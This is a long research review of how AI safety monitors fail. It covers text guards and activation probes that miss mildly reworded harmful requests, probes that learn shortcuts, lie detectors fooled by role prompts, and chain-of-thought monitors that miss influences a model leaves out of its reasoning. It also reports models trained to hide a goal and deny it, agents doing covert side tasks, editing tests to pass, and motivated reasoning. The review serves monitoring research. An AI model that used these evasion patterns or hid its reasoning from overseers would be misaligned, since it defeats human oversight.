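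Karne dropped 67 requests, including 29 that the model refused to rewrite, and sent each version of the other 647 to Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, eight times. A request counted as answered if at least one of the eight replies gave harmful help. This threshold is low but realistic, since a user can ask again. Gemma answered 12 requests in the blunt wording, 71 in the direct wording and 340 in the indirect wording. It refused 344 requests all eight times in the blunt wording but answered them in at least one milder wording.

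### What the monitors flagged

Four of the seven monitors were text guards. The other three were a linear probe, an attention probe and Latent Guard, which all work on Gemma's activations. Each monitor kept its 1% WildChat threshold at all three levels. In the table, a miss means that the monitor passed one of the 344 requests in a wording that Gemma answered.

| Monitor | Flagged, indirect | Flagged, direct | Flagged, blunt | AUROC, indirect | Recall on answered requests, indirect | Misses out of 344 |
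|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 0.70 | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 0.85 | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 0.96 | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 59% | 74% | 76% | 0.86 | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 43% | 79% | 94% | 0.91 | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 45% | 94% | 99% | 0.92 | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 72% | 87% | 0.83 | 24% | 261 |

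The best monitor missed about 44% of the 344 requests, and the worst missed more than 90%. Combining monitors caught few of the missed requests. The reasoning guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, depended least on wording, but its verdicts were the least stable. Its scores cluster so tightly just below 1 that between 17% and 25% of its verdicts changed from one run to the next, so Karne took the majority verdict from three runs.

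Working from activations did not help, because Gemma's activations also shift with the wording. Karne measured how far each request lay along the direction from typical harmless prompts to typical harmful ones, in standard deviations of harmless traffic. The 344 requests averaged 3.8 standard deviations lower in the mildest wording that Gemma answered than in the blunt wording. Among the indirect requests, those that Gemma refused averaged 3.1 and those that it answered averaged 1.2. Latent Guard scores prompts along the same direction and flags those above 2.1, so it tends to miss the indirect requests that Gemma answers.

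### Why AUROC stays high

As WildGuard's results showed earlier, a harmful request can outscore most harmless ones and still fall below the threshold. To estimate how large the gap can get, suppose that harmless and harmful scores both follow bell curves of the same width, and that the averages are d standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2) and recall = Φ(d − 2.33)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations, and 2.33 is the point that only 1% of harmless scores exceed. With d = 3.29, AUROC is 0.99 and recall is 83%. With d = 1.99, AUROC is still 0.92, but recall is 37%. The attention probe behaved much like this. Between the direct and indirect wordings its AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.92, while the share of requests it flagged fell from 94% to 45%.

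The gap isn't limited to mild wording. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports that a monitor for high-stakes requests had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of them at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. Another monitor, which watched an AI agent for signs that it would obey injected instructions, had an AUROC of 0.922 and caught none of 38 cases. Gao treats that result as provisional because the plan required at least 40 cases. The test was also strict, because a false alarm on any of ten attempts at a task counted against the whole task. If attempts are independent, a monitor that raises false alarms on 5% of them will raise at least one on about 40% of such tasks.

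Monitors also miss more requests when the operator accepts fewer false alarms. When Karne let the monitors flag only 0.1% of harmless prompts, the misses ranged from 298 for WildGuard to all 344 for Qwen3Guard. At 10%, WildGuard missed 39 and Llama Guard 3 still missed 272. Real operators may need a limit stricter than 1%. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a production safeguard that refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Karne did not test that system, so its recall on mildly worded requests is unknown.

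The counts in the table also depend on which harmless traffic is used to set the thresholds. The thresholds that flagged 1% of WildChat flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real chatbot conversations. When Karne reset them to flag 1% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, every monitor missed more, between 258 and 330 of the 344. With either collection, the monitors caught refused requests more often than answered ones.

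### Recall on the requests a model would answer

A harmful request does damage only if the monitor passes it and the model answers it:

harmful requests that succeed = requests the model would answer × (1 − recall on those requests)

Ordinary recall counts every harmful request equally, including those the model would refuse on its own. Llama Guard 3 flagged about 609 of the 647 blunt requests, but Gemma would have answered only 12 of the 647, and Llama Guard 3 flagged six of those 12. It flagged 95 of the indirectly worded requests, of which Gemma would have answered 14. The linear probe flagged about 277 indirect requests, and Gemma had refused roughly 206 of them on all eight attempts.

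Engineers of autonomous vehicles and drones had already adopted a similar principle. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) defined a monitor's "safety gain" as the safety of the system with the monitor minus its safety without it. They stress that the figure applies only to one model and one range of inputs. Karne's results support this. A second target model, Qwen3-32B, answered 482 indirect requests, and it refused 470 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were worded more mildly. The four text guards missed between 195 and 422 of those 470, although the guards' scores had not changed.

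Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that published figures for guards add the guard's blocks to the model's own refusals, which hides how much the guard contributed. Catching a request that the model refuses has some value as a backup, since a later version of the model might answer it. But a score that counts these catches in full can rank a redundant monitor above a useful one.

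A monitor may have lower recall on the requests a model answers than on those it refuses simply because the answered requests are less severe. Karne partly addressed this by splitting the indirect requests into eight categories of harm. In every category, the text guards' average recall was 1.13 to 1.88 times as high on refused requests as on answered ones, but severity can still vary within a category. The fall in flag rates from blunt to indirect wording doesn't have this problem, because it compares two wordings of the same request.

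It is also hard to decide what counts as an answer. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) counted a reply as an answer if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals. In an audit of 135 such replies to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised, or refused in words that weren't on the list. Karne used a language model to judge whole replies, and two annotators checked 300 of its labels. They agreed with it almost perfectly on refusals. Most of the disagreements were over replies that the judge had labelled evasive but the annotators considered harmful help, so Karne's counts of answered requests are probably too low.

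### Is a milder request a milder harm?

The grading of Gemma's answers against the original requests, described earlier, suggests that mild wording does not make a request less harmful, and so does not justify answering it or letting it past a monitor. Of the 344 requests, 297 (86%) had an answer that both automatic graders rated harmful. Two annotators then read 200 of the answers without knowing that Gemma might have received a different wording. One rated 198 answers and judged that all of them gave the user what the original request asked for in usable form. The other judged the same of 194 out of 200.

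Such grading is necessary because a model that stops refusing does not always give a harmful reply. In *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), replacing the words that most often provoke refusals lowered refusal rates on harmful prompts by about 8 to 20 percentage points in six small and mid-sized models, but the share of harmful replies rose by less than 3 points in each. That experiment replaced single words and used other models, which may explain much of the contrast with Gemma. It also used GuardReasoner to judge the replies, and Feng and colleagues had found that a refusal sentence can make this guard label harmful text as safe.

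Benchmark errors may also explain some misses. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper about a guard of the same name, lists indirectly phrased harm among the guard's real failures, but it also reports figurative or plainly innocent prompts that the test data labelled "harmful". Such errors could account for some of the 47 requests that came without an answer and that both graders rated harmful, but they can't explain most of the 297.

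The grading doesn't fully answer the objection. If people with innocent reasons prefer mild wording, then mild wording is evidence of innocence, and part of the fall in flag rates is justified. Estimating that part would require knowing how often harmless and malicious users choose each wording, which Karne's data don't show. But an answer that contains usable harmful instructions is dangerous whoever receives it, so the user's probable innocence only partly justifies a monitor's failure to flag it.

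### Changing the activations but not the text

Rewriting a request changes many things besides its explicitness. The indirect versions were also the longest, with a median of 46 tokens, compared with 20 for the direct versions and 32 for the blunt ones. The steering test described earlier avoids this problem by leaving the text unchanged. Adding the average difference between blunt and indirect wordings to Qwen3Guard's activations raised its flag rate from 26% to 100%, and adding a difference computed from harmless prompts raised it to 96%.

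Bluntness in harmless text has much the same effect inside Qwen3Guard as real evidence of harm. The bluntness difference taken from harmless prompts moved the activations 3.8 standard deviations along the guard's own harm direction, slightly more than the 3.3 produced by the difference taken from harmful requests. Bluntness also has a separate effect, because half of the full change raised the flag rate to 91% and still raised it to 57% after Karne removed the part along the harm direction.

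The test doesn't show that the guard uses this exact direction when it processes ordinary text. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove that, to a first approximation, infinitely many steering directions have the same effect on a model's output, because adding a component that the later layers ignore changes nothing. In one experiment, two directions more than 120 degrees apart had nearly the same effect on the sentiment of a model's answers. Karne also steered only harmful requests and not harmless ones, so the full change might make Qwen3Guard flag almost anything.

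### Where the measurements apply

All 647 requests are single messages in English, so the results don't cover harm that builds up over a conversation. Only 46% of the harmless prompts used to set the thresholds are single messages in English. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-32B are mid-sized open models, and only the text guards were tested against both. Recall on blunt requests that Gemma answers is based on 12 cases, too few to compare monitors reliably.

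Mishra and colleagues provide some independent support, using 15 models and a different set of reworded prompts. Llama Guard 3 flagged harmful prompts 4.2 times as often when a model refused them as when it answered them. They accept explicitness as an explanation for monitors that read the model's activations at the end of the request, but not for those that read them just before the reply. By that point the activations largely reflect whether the model will refuse, so a monitor that uses them tends to miss the harmful requests that the model does not refuse.

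We don't know how often harmful requests are worded mildly outside the laboratory. Gemma answered 60 of the 647 requests in the benchmarks' original wording, compared with 71 in the direct wording and 340 in the indirect wording. If real users write as the benchmarks do, the monitors' overall recall will be much higher than their recall on the indirect wording. Most of the requests they miss would still be ones that the model answers.

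## What do activation probes respond to, and can they find harm in a long input?

An activation probe takes the protected model's activations as input, and these carry information about context and meaning as well as individual words. A probe could therefore tell a harmful request from a harmless one that uses the same vocabulary. Whether it does depends on which features it learned from its training data and how it combines evidence across tokens.

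### Probes that learned where a prompt came from

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested a common method of building probes on seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt and trained a simple classifier to separate one harmful dataset from one harmless dataset. On new prompts from the same two datasets, the probes were more than 98% accurate.

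They then tried the probes on other datasets. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. On HarmBench and AdvBench, two other sets of harmful requests, these probes flagged between 0% and 43% of the prompts. The probes also flagged 5% to 21% of the harmless instructions in the Dolly dataset.

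A threshold too strict for the new data would explain the low recall, but not why the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's harmful prompts than of Dolly's harmless ones in six of the seven models. In the largest Llama model, it flagged 0.5% of the harmful prompts and 5.4% of the harmless ones. A probe that responded to harm would flag a larger share of the harmful prompts at any threshold. One plausible cause is the form of the prompts. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions, so a probe that had learned to separate questions from instructions would flag almost nothing in HarmBench. However, Wang and colleagues did not isolate this feature, and WildGuard's training data has the opposite association, with questions mostly safe.

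A baseline classifier that only counts words and short word sequences reached between 84% and 100% accuracy on prompts from the training datasets, and usually more than 95%. The probes' 98% accuracy is therefore unimpressive, because words alone are nearly enough to solve this task, but the comparison doesn't show that the probes use the same words.

In a more direct test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content in four of the harmful datasets with something innocent, keeping the grammar and length of each prompt. The probes wrongly flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts, an accuracy of 8% to 37%. They also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words. Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn typical phrasing and trigger words instead of harm.

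When GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. This fits the paper's conclusion, but also a cruder one, that the probes pass anything that doesn't resemble their one harmful dataset. Testing paraphrased harmful prompts would have helped distinguish the two. The low recall on HarmBench suggests that the probes would have passed many of those too.

The results are convincing about these probes but much less so about probes in general. When a probe is trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset, each example's label also identifies its source, so the probe can use any difference in topic, length or phrasing as a shortcut. Wang and colleagues call superficial learning "inherent to the probing paradigm" because it persisted when they changed the layer, the type of classifier, and whether the model was instruction-tuned, but they trained all of those variants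 on the same kind of dataset pair.

Wang and colleagues also report that three of the models, when asked whether a prompt was harmful, answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in each of four datasets. The information was therefore probably available in the activations, and the probes did not use it. That comparison left out the cleaned prompts, so it doesn't show how much the models' answers depend on phrasing.

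### Probes compared with keywords

A fairer test trains the probe on harmful and harmless prompts that share their vocabulary. XSTest allows this because its 200 unsafe prompts reuse the alarming words of its 250 safe ones. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained linear probes on XSTest for four base models and tested them only on types of prompt left out of training. The probes had AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier, which counted short sequences of characters, so the probes clearly respond to something beyond the words.

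The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank on other data. Tsatsos tested the same probes on OR-Bench prompts, 655 of them harmful and 1,319 harmless but harmful-sounding. The text classifier's AUROC was 0.64, and the probes beat it by 0.20 in one model, 0.11 in another, and only 0.03 and 0.06 in the other two. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the harmful prompts and 29% to 42% of the harmless ones. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so the false alarms came mostly from prompts that sound harmful. Some may be labeling errors, since the labels come from OR-Bench's own moderation process, but it would take many errors to explain a rate of 29% or more.

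The probes' thresholds also did not transfer from one dataset to the other. Tsatsos set each probe's threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. At those thresholds, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful prompts in OR-Bench, because those prompts scored lower overall. This probably explains some of the collapse that Wang and colleagues measured.

Tsatsos mainly tested whether a probe still works after developers train the model further. He applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model, a chat model and a model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC on XSTest changed by at most 0.027, which suggests that developers may not need to retrain a probe for every release. However, the transferred probes still wrongly flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless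 but alarming prompts on the reasoning models.

A probe that responds to the appearance of harm would raise false alarms like these and also miss harmful requests that look harmless. In Karne's tests, probes flagged fewer than half of the requests that implied a harmful aim in mild words.

### Spurious correlations in lie detectors

Some probes are meant to detect lies by the model instead of harmful requests from the user. They are especially prone to learning shortcuts, because it is hard to make a model lie without changing other things too. Researchers often tell the model to lie, or give it a role that calls for lying. A probe trained on the results may learn to recognize the instruction or the role rather than the lying itself.

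von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight published probes on three models that were playing characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The dataset has 8,916 responses. When each answer appeared with the prompt that had produced it, most of the probes looked good, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But the false answers always came with a character prompt and the true ones with the default assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by telling the prompts apart.

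Von Klinski and colleagues then placed both answers after the same character prompt. One probe's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another's from 0.86 to 0.44. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe usually ranks the false answer as more truthful than the true one. Two of the better probes barely changed, and both were trained on data in which the honest and dishonest examples share the same kind of prompt.

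To find out what the other probes were responding to, the team built three tests in which the truth conflicts with a suspected cue. In the first, the context makes a false answer more likely than the true one. In the second, the prompt describes a character who privately holds a false belief. In the third, only the wrong answer follows a formatting instruction.

The earlier probes did worst on the third test. All but one had AUROCs of 0.39 or lower, and the exception gave reversed scores on two of the other tests. The lowest AUROC was 0.03, which means that in 97% of pairs that probe rated a false answer that followed instructions as more truthful than a true answer that broke them. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that a lie and a broken instruction may produce similar activations because developers train models both to be honest and to follow instructions.

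They also trained a new probe on simple facts, adding questions with prompts to answer incorrectly, so that obedience no longer correlated with truth. This probe scored 1.00 on all three tests, but they had designed its training data to break the links being tested. Its AUROC of 0.98 on the shared character prompts is more informative, because its training data contained no such characters. There are probably more cues to find. On Gemma 4, one of the earlier probes scored almost perfectly on all three tests but only 0.17 on the shared character prompts, so it must have responded to some other cue.

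The results depend on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's answers as its default assistant. A probe that follows the character's beliefs fails by this definition, though it may be accurately detecting what the model treats as true while in that role. The definition suits a monitor that protects users from false statements better than one that looks for deceptive intent, because an actor who recites a false line isn't trying to deceive anyone.

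### Probes trained on varied falsehoods

The most favourable evidence comes from a much larger and more varied training set. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds and labelled each by whether the model's last reply contradicts something it had reason to know. They balanced the two labels and controlled for length and number of messages. Where a model had written its own lies, they added replies written for it, so that authorship would not reveal the label.

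Their probes are also more flexible than linear probes. The most flexible is a small transformer that combines activations across many tokens and six layers. On Kimi K3, a large open model, it reached an AUROC of 0.98 when monitoring coding agents, compared with 0.89 for an average of linear probes. On other large models, the simpler probes were nearly as good.

The agents in these tests had an ordinary task, and some also had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. After each step, the monitor inserted a question about whether the agent had done something the user hadn't asked for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on the two sets of tasks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that read only the agent's actions. The difference was larger at a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, the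 best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than a text monitor based on Kimi K3. The probes kept improving as the training set grew, with no sign of levelling off.

Several features of the comparison favour the probes. The text monitors did not see the agent's system prompt, while the activations can carry information from it. But knowing that a side task existed would not have been enough, because the steps before the agent began it counted as harmless. The main comparison leaves out monitors based on commercial models such as Claude Opus 5.5 because those models blocked too many of the requests. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the 1% threshold on the test episodes, so an operator who sets it in advance could see a different false alarm rate.

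They also tested the probes on eight models that had been fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The probes had an AUROC above 0.90 on five of them, but so did a much simpler method, which asks the model whether it told the truth and compares how likely it is to answer "yes" or "no". The median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913 for the simpler method and 0.908 for the probes.

One of the eight models pursued its goal only with enterprise customers. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials to those customers but just 2% of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model in its free-tier role may not "believe" that it has the goal. This is the flat-earther problem again, but here an auditor would want to know about the goal.

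These probes were trained mostly on short artificial conversations but still worked on agents carrying out long tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that probes can only learn superficial patterns. However, a high AUROC doesn't show which cue a probe relies on, and nobody can list every feature that happens to correlate with falsehood in 28 kinds of transcript.

Developers have a growing reason to want monitors that read activations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's researchers expect a model's output and written reasoning to become less informative, because models will do more of their thinking without writing it down. He reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations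 into text, but his team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool made of two language models. The first describes an activation in words, the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone, and training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions pointed to cases where the model took a situation for a test without saying so. The tool doesn't need labeled examples of harm, so it avoids the shortcuts that come from labels. But training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so auditors have to check them by other methods.

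### How a probe combines its tokens

Most probes score each token and then combine the scores into one, a step called pooling. Mean pooling takes the average, so a short harmful passage in a long input can have little effect on the final score.

A moving-average probe keeps a running score that gives most weight to recent tokens, and takes its highest value. With sⱼ as the score of token j and f as the final score:

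Eⱼ = α × sⱼ + (1 − α) × Eⱼ₋₁, with E₀ = 0, and f = the largest Eⱼ

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues introduced this design for long inputs in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They set α to 0.5, so the last four tokens supply about 94% of the weight. They tested probes on detecting attempts to get instructions for biological weapons. The mean probe did worse than the smallest separate language model they tried, which needs about 0.6% as much computation as the protected model. The moving-average probe did better than a separate model that needs about 2%.

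An attention probe first passes each token's activations through a small network, which gives a list of numbers yⱼ. It then uses two learned lists, q for the weights and v for the scores:

f = Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ) × (v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)

In practice a probe has several such pairs, called heads, and adds their results. The weights are always positive, so every harmless token lowers the average a little.

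To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues designed MultiMax, which takes the single highest score for each head h:

f = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

They also built a rolling-window probe. It calculates an attention-weighted average within every stretch of w neighbouring tokens, normally ten, and takes the highest:

Rₜ = Σⱼ aⱼ × (v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ aⱼ, for j from t − w + 1 to t, and f = the largest Rₜ

where aⱼ = exp(q·yⱼ) is the attention weight from before.

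The table applies each rule, with one head, to an input containing a harmful passage of 20 consecutive tokens. Each token in the passage scores 5, and every other token scores −1. The attention probe results assume that a token scoring 5 gets 100 times the weight of a token scoring −1, and the rolling window results assume that all ten tokens in the window count equally. The last column instead uses a harmless input of 10,000 tokens in which one stray token scores 5.

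| Pooling | Harmful passage in 100 tokens | Harmful passage in 10,000 tokens | One stray token in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| Moving average | 5.00 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| Attention | 4.77 | 0.00 | −0.94 |
| MultiMax | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Rolling window | 5.00 | 5.00 | −0.40 |

Attention delays the dilution to longer inputs but doesn't prevent it. The same attention probe would score −0.99 on an input of a million tokens. MultiMax avoids dilution, but it can't distinguish a harmful passage from one stray token. The rolling window can distinguish them unless the stray token dominates the attention weights in its window.

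Every rule that takes a maximum has a further problem with long inputs. Each additional position is another chance for a harmless stretch of text to score above the threshold. If each position does so with probability p, independently of the rest, an input with m positions causes a false alarm with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

If each position has a one-in-a-million chance (p) of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 0.01% with 100 positions, 1% with 10,000 and 59% with 900,000. Neighbouring positions overlap and their errors tend to coincide, so the real increase is slower, but a threshold that works for short messages can still be far too low for long ones.

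### Long inputs in the Gemini tests

Kramár and colleagues measured both kinds of error on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their long inputs were mostly code, and those in the harmless set averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The probes in the table were trained only on short inputs, except for the one marked otherwise. The last row shows Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify the input.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs |
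|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, linear | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Moving average, linear | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Rolling window with attention | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

Consistent with the arithmetic, the two averaging probes missed most of the long attacks and raised few false alarms, while the moving average and MultiMax caught nearly all the attacks but raised many more false alarms. MultiMax's false alarm rate on long inputs varied widely between versions. It was 82% with 20 heads, and 44% when Kramár and colleagues trained a probe with attention and switched to the maximum only after training.

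Part of these differences comes from the thresholds. Kramár and colleagues chose them on short inputs, so a probe whose scores rise with length will raise more false alarms on long inputs, even if it still tends to score harmful ones above harmless ones. Separate thresholds for short and long inputs might improve MultiMax's results considerably, but they couldn't help a mean probe whose scores for harmful and harmless long inputs are almost the same.

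Training on long inputs also solved the problem for the attention probe, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. The rolling window gets close to the same result without that expense. It beat the mean and attention probes in at least 99.6% of statistical resamples, but its results were not statistically distinguishable from those of the other leading designs.

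Each of these long attacks consists of a complete harmful request placed before, after or among whole code repositories, so the harm is in one compact passage. The results therefore don't show whether a rolling window of ten tokens could detect harm spread thinly over a long document.

Better pooling also does little to change the features a probe responds to. The rolling-window probe missed 26% of the attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reworded. The prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. The moving-average probe missed only 5% of the conversations that turned harmful but also flagged 75% of the harmless conversations about security.

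### When the maximum does worse

The ranking of the pooling rules reverses on a different task. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. Of the six pooling rules they compared on six outside datasets, attention, the mean, and an average weighted by the token scores did better than the maximum, the last token and a simple rolling window.

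McKenzie and colleagues think this is because the stakes of a conversation depend on its whole context, which a maximum doesn't capture. Suppose every token of a high-stakes conversation scores 0.5, while a harmless conversation of 100 tokens scores −1 everywhere except for one alarming word that scores 3. The mean correctly ranks the high-stakes conversation higher (0.5 against −0.96), but the maximum ranks the harmless one higher (3 against 0.5). The exception among the six datasets was a set of medical dialogues, where the maximum did nearly as well as the mean, perhaps because a few specific words there reveal the stakes.

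The two results are compatible because a maximum suits harm that sits in one passage of a long input, while an average suits evidence that builds up across a short one. An operator usually doesn't know in advance which kind of input will come next. Averaging over everything also causes problems in conversations of normal length, because the probes were less reliable on high-stakes content in a mostly harmless context and on jokes about serious subjects.

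McKenzie and colleagues removed the training examples that a word-counting classifier found easiest, but keywords still misled the finished probe, which rated a remark about leaving through an emergency exit as high-stakes. Their best probe had an average AUROC above 0.91 and caught 43% of the high-stakes cases at a false positive rate of 1%. The best prompted language model caught 55%.

Another option is to use the protected model's own attention, which can combine relevant evidence from anywhere in the input. Cunningham and colleagues added a question at the end of the input, asking whether it contained harmful biological information, and trained a probe on the activations at the last token. The probe did about as well as the moving average, but it needed roughly 3% of the protected model's computation, compared with about 0.1% for the moving average. The questions that Hollinsworth and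 colleagues inserted after each agent step work in the same way. In the longer episodes, general questions caused false alarms, and they had to ask specifically about a hidden side task. A monitor that needs such a specific question depends on its operator guessing what kind of misbehaviour to ask about.

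## What leads a monitor that reads chain of thought astray?

A chain-of-thought monitor usually receives the task, the model's written reasoning, and its final answer or actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes monitors that review an agent's actions, its reasoning or both. Most of these monitors are general language models following a written prompt, so unlike text guards, they don't learn their shortcuts from a labelled monitoring dataset.

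Suppose a coding agent edits a test file. It may be repairing a faulty test or making broken code appear to work, and the edit alone may not show which. If the agent writes in its reasoning that the code can't pass and the tests will have to change, its intent is clear. An open statement of intent is an easy cue because it is short and plainly worded, and the monitor doesn't have to understand the code. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended monitoring because developers can search the reasoning for an intent to misbehave, though they acknowledged that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed.

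A monitor that reads chain of thought can err for three reasons. The evidence may be absent from the text, in which case stronger monitors and human readers will miss the same cases. The monitor may give one part of the text too much weight, in which case changing only that part will change the verdict. Or the monitor may be too weak to follow the task, in which case a stronger model reading the same text will do much better.

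### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, tested seven reasoning models on four kinds of task: choosing between two everyday options, rating things such as essays and job candidates, answering very hard multiple-choice questions, and writing code with a free choice of software library. Each prompt contained an irrelevant detail, such as a remark about how a company treats its workers, that pushed the model towards a different answer. In the multiple-choice task, the detail was a pattern in the positions of the correct answers to earlier examples.

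Every detail came in two forms. The implicit form was usually a casual aside, while in the explicit form the prompt included an instruction to act on the detail and to leave it out of the reasoning and the answer. A monitor based on GPT-5 then read the model's reasoning and judged whether the detail had influenced the answer. Duzan and Cooper Stickland told the monitor which detail to look for, a large advantage that a monitor in ordinary use wouldn't have.

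The table shows how often the monitor reported an influence, first where the model's behaviour had changed and then where it had not.

| Task | Changed, implicit | Changed, explicit | Unchanged, implicit | Unchanged, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choice | 16% | 62% | 3% | 39% |
| Rating | 57% | 68% | 28% | 47% |
| Multiple choice | 19% | 60% | 9% | 25% |
| Coding | 93% | 94% | 22% | 15 of 15 cases |

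In the everyday choices, the implicit details changed between 31% and 53% of decisions, depending on the model, but the monitor caught only 16% of these changes. It caught 62% when the user had asked the model to hide the influence, because the models often repeated the instruction in their reasoning. Coding was the exception, since the models usually discussed the aside openly before picking a library. Detection therefore depended on whether the models mentioned the influence in their reasoning.

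Most of these misses are consistent with the evidence being absent from the reasoning. A human annotator read the reasoning in 120 cases where behaviour had changed, without knowing the monitor's verdicts. The annotator found signs of the influence in only 4 of the 80 cases that the monitor had passed. Counting a detection by any of five monitors raised the implicit figures only to 27% for everyday choices and 21% for multiple choice.

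Two features of the study may exaggerate the problem. Duzan and Cooper Stickland included an everyday choice if the model had made it in at least four of five runs without the detail, so some of the later switches probably happened by chance and left nothing to detect. Anthropic provides only summaries of the three Claude models' reasoning, and the full text might have mentioned more. But the summaries can't explain the low detection on multiple-choice questions, where the monitor caught an average of 5% of changed answers across six models, including three whose full reasoning was available.

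Ordinary instructions from a developer can make bias harder to detect. When a system prompt told the models to focus on practical factors, detection in the everyday choices fell from 16% to 5%, though the irrelevant details changed almost as many decisions as before. In the rating task, an instruction to judge only the substance lowered detection from 57% to 25%. A developer might add such an instruction to reduce bias, see that the reasoning no longer mentions the irrelevant detail, and wrongly conclude that the bias was gone.

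Detection improves when a model has to write its reasoning down to reach the answer. Duzan and Cooper Stickland replaced some of the simple asides with scattered facts about who owned which company, so that the model had to connect several of them to link an option to the misconduct. Detection in the everyday choices rose from 12% to 51% overall, and from 6% to 76% for Claude Opus 4.5. However, a model has to reveal less in its written reasoning when it can work out more silently, and Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 could follow chains of six links without writing anything down. Their accuracy without written reasoning fell sharply only when the chains reached 15 links.

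### Justifications that win over a small monitor

Reasoning can also contain all the relevant facts and still argue for the wrong conclusion. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied motivated reasoning, in which a model works towards a fixed conclusion by stressing the points in its favour and playing down the rest. The text could accurately record how the model reached its answer, without leaving out any influence, and still mislead a reader because the reasoning is biased.

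Howe and Carroll trained copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred outputs. One copy learned to comply with harmful requests, and the others learned to prefer safe options, risky options, immediate payoffs or delayed ones. Each copy was then given a "constitution", a list of principles that required the opposite behaviour. As training went on, the copies broke the principles more often and wrote more elaborate justifications. One copy recommended an immediate payoff even though its constitution called for the greatest long-term benefit, arguing in part that the money might not be needed in a year.

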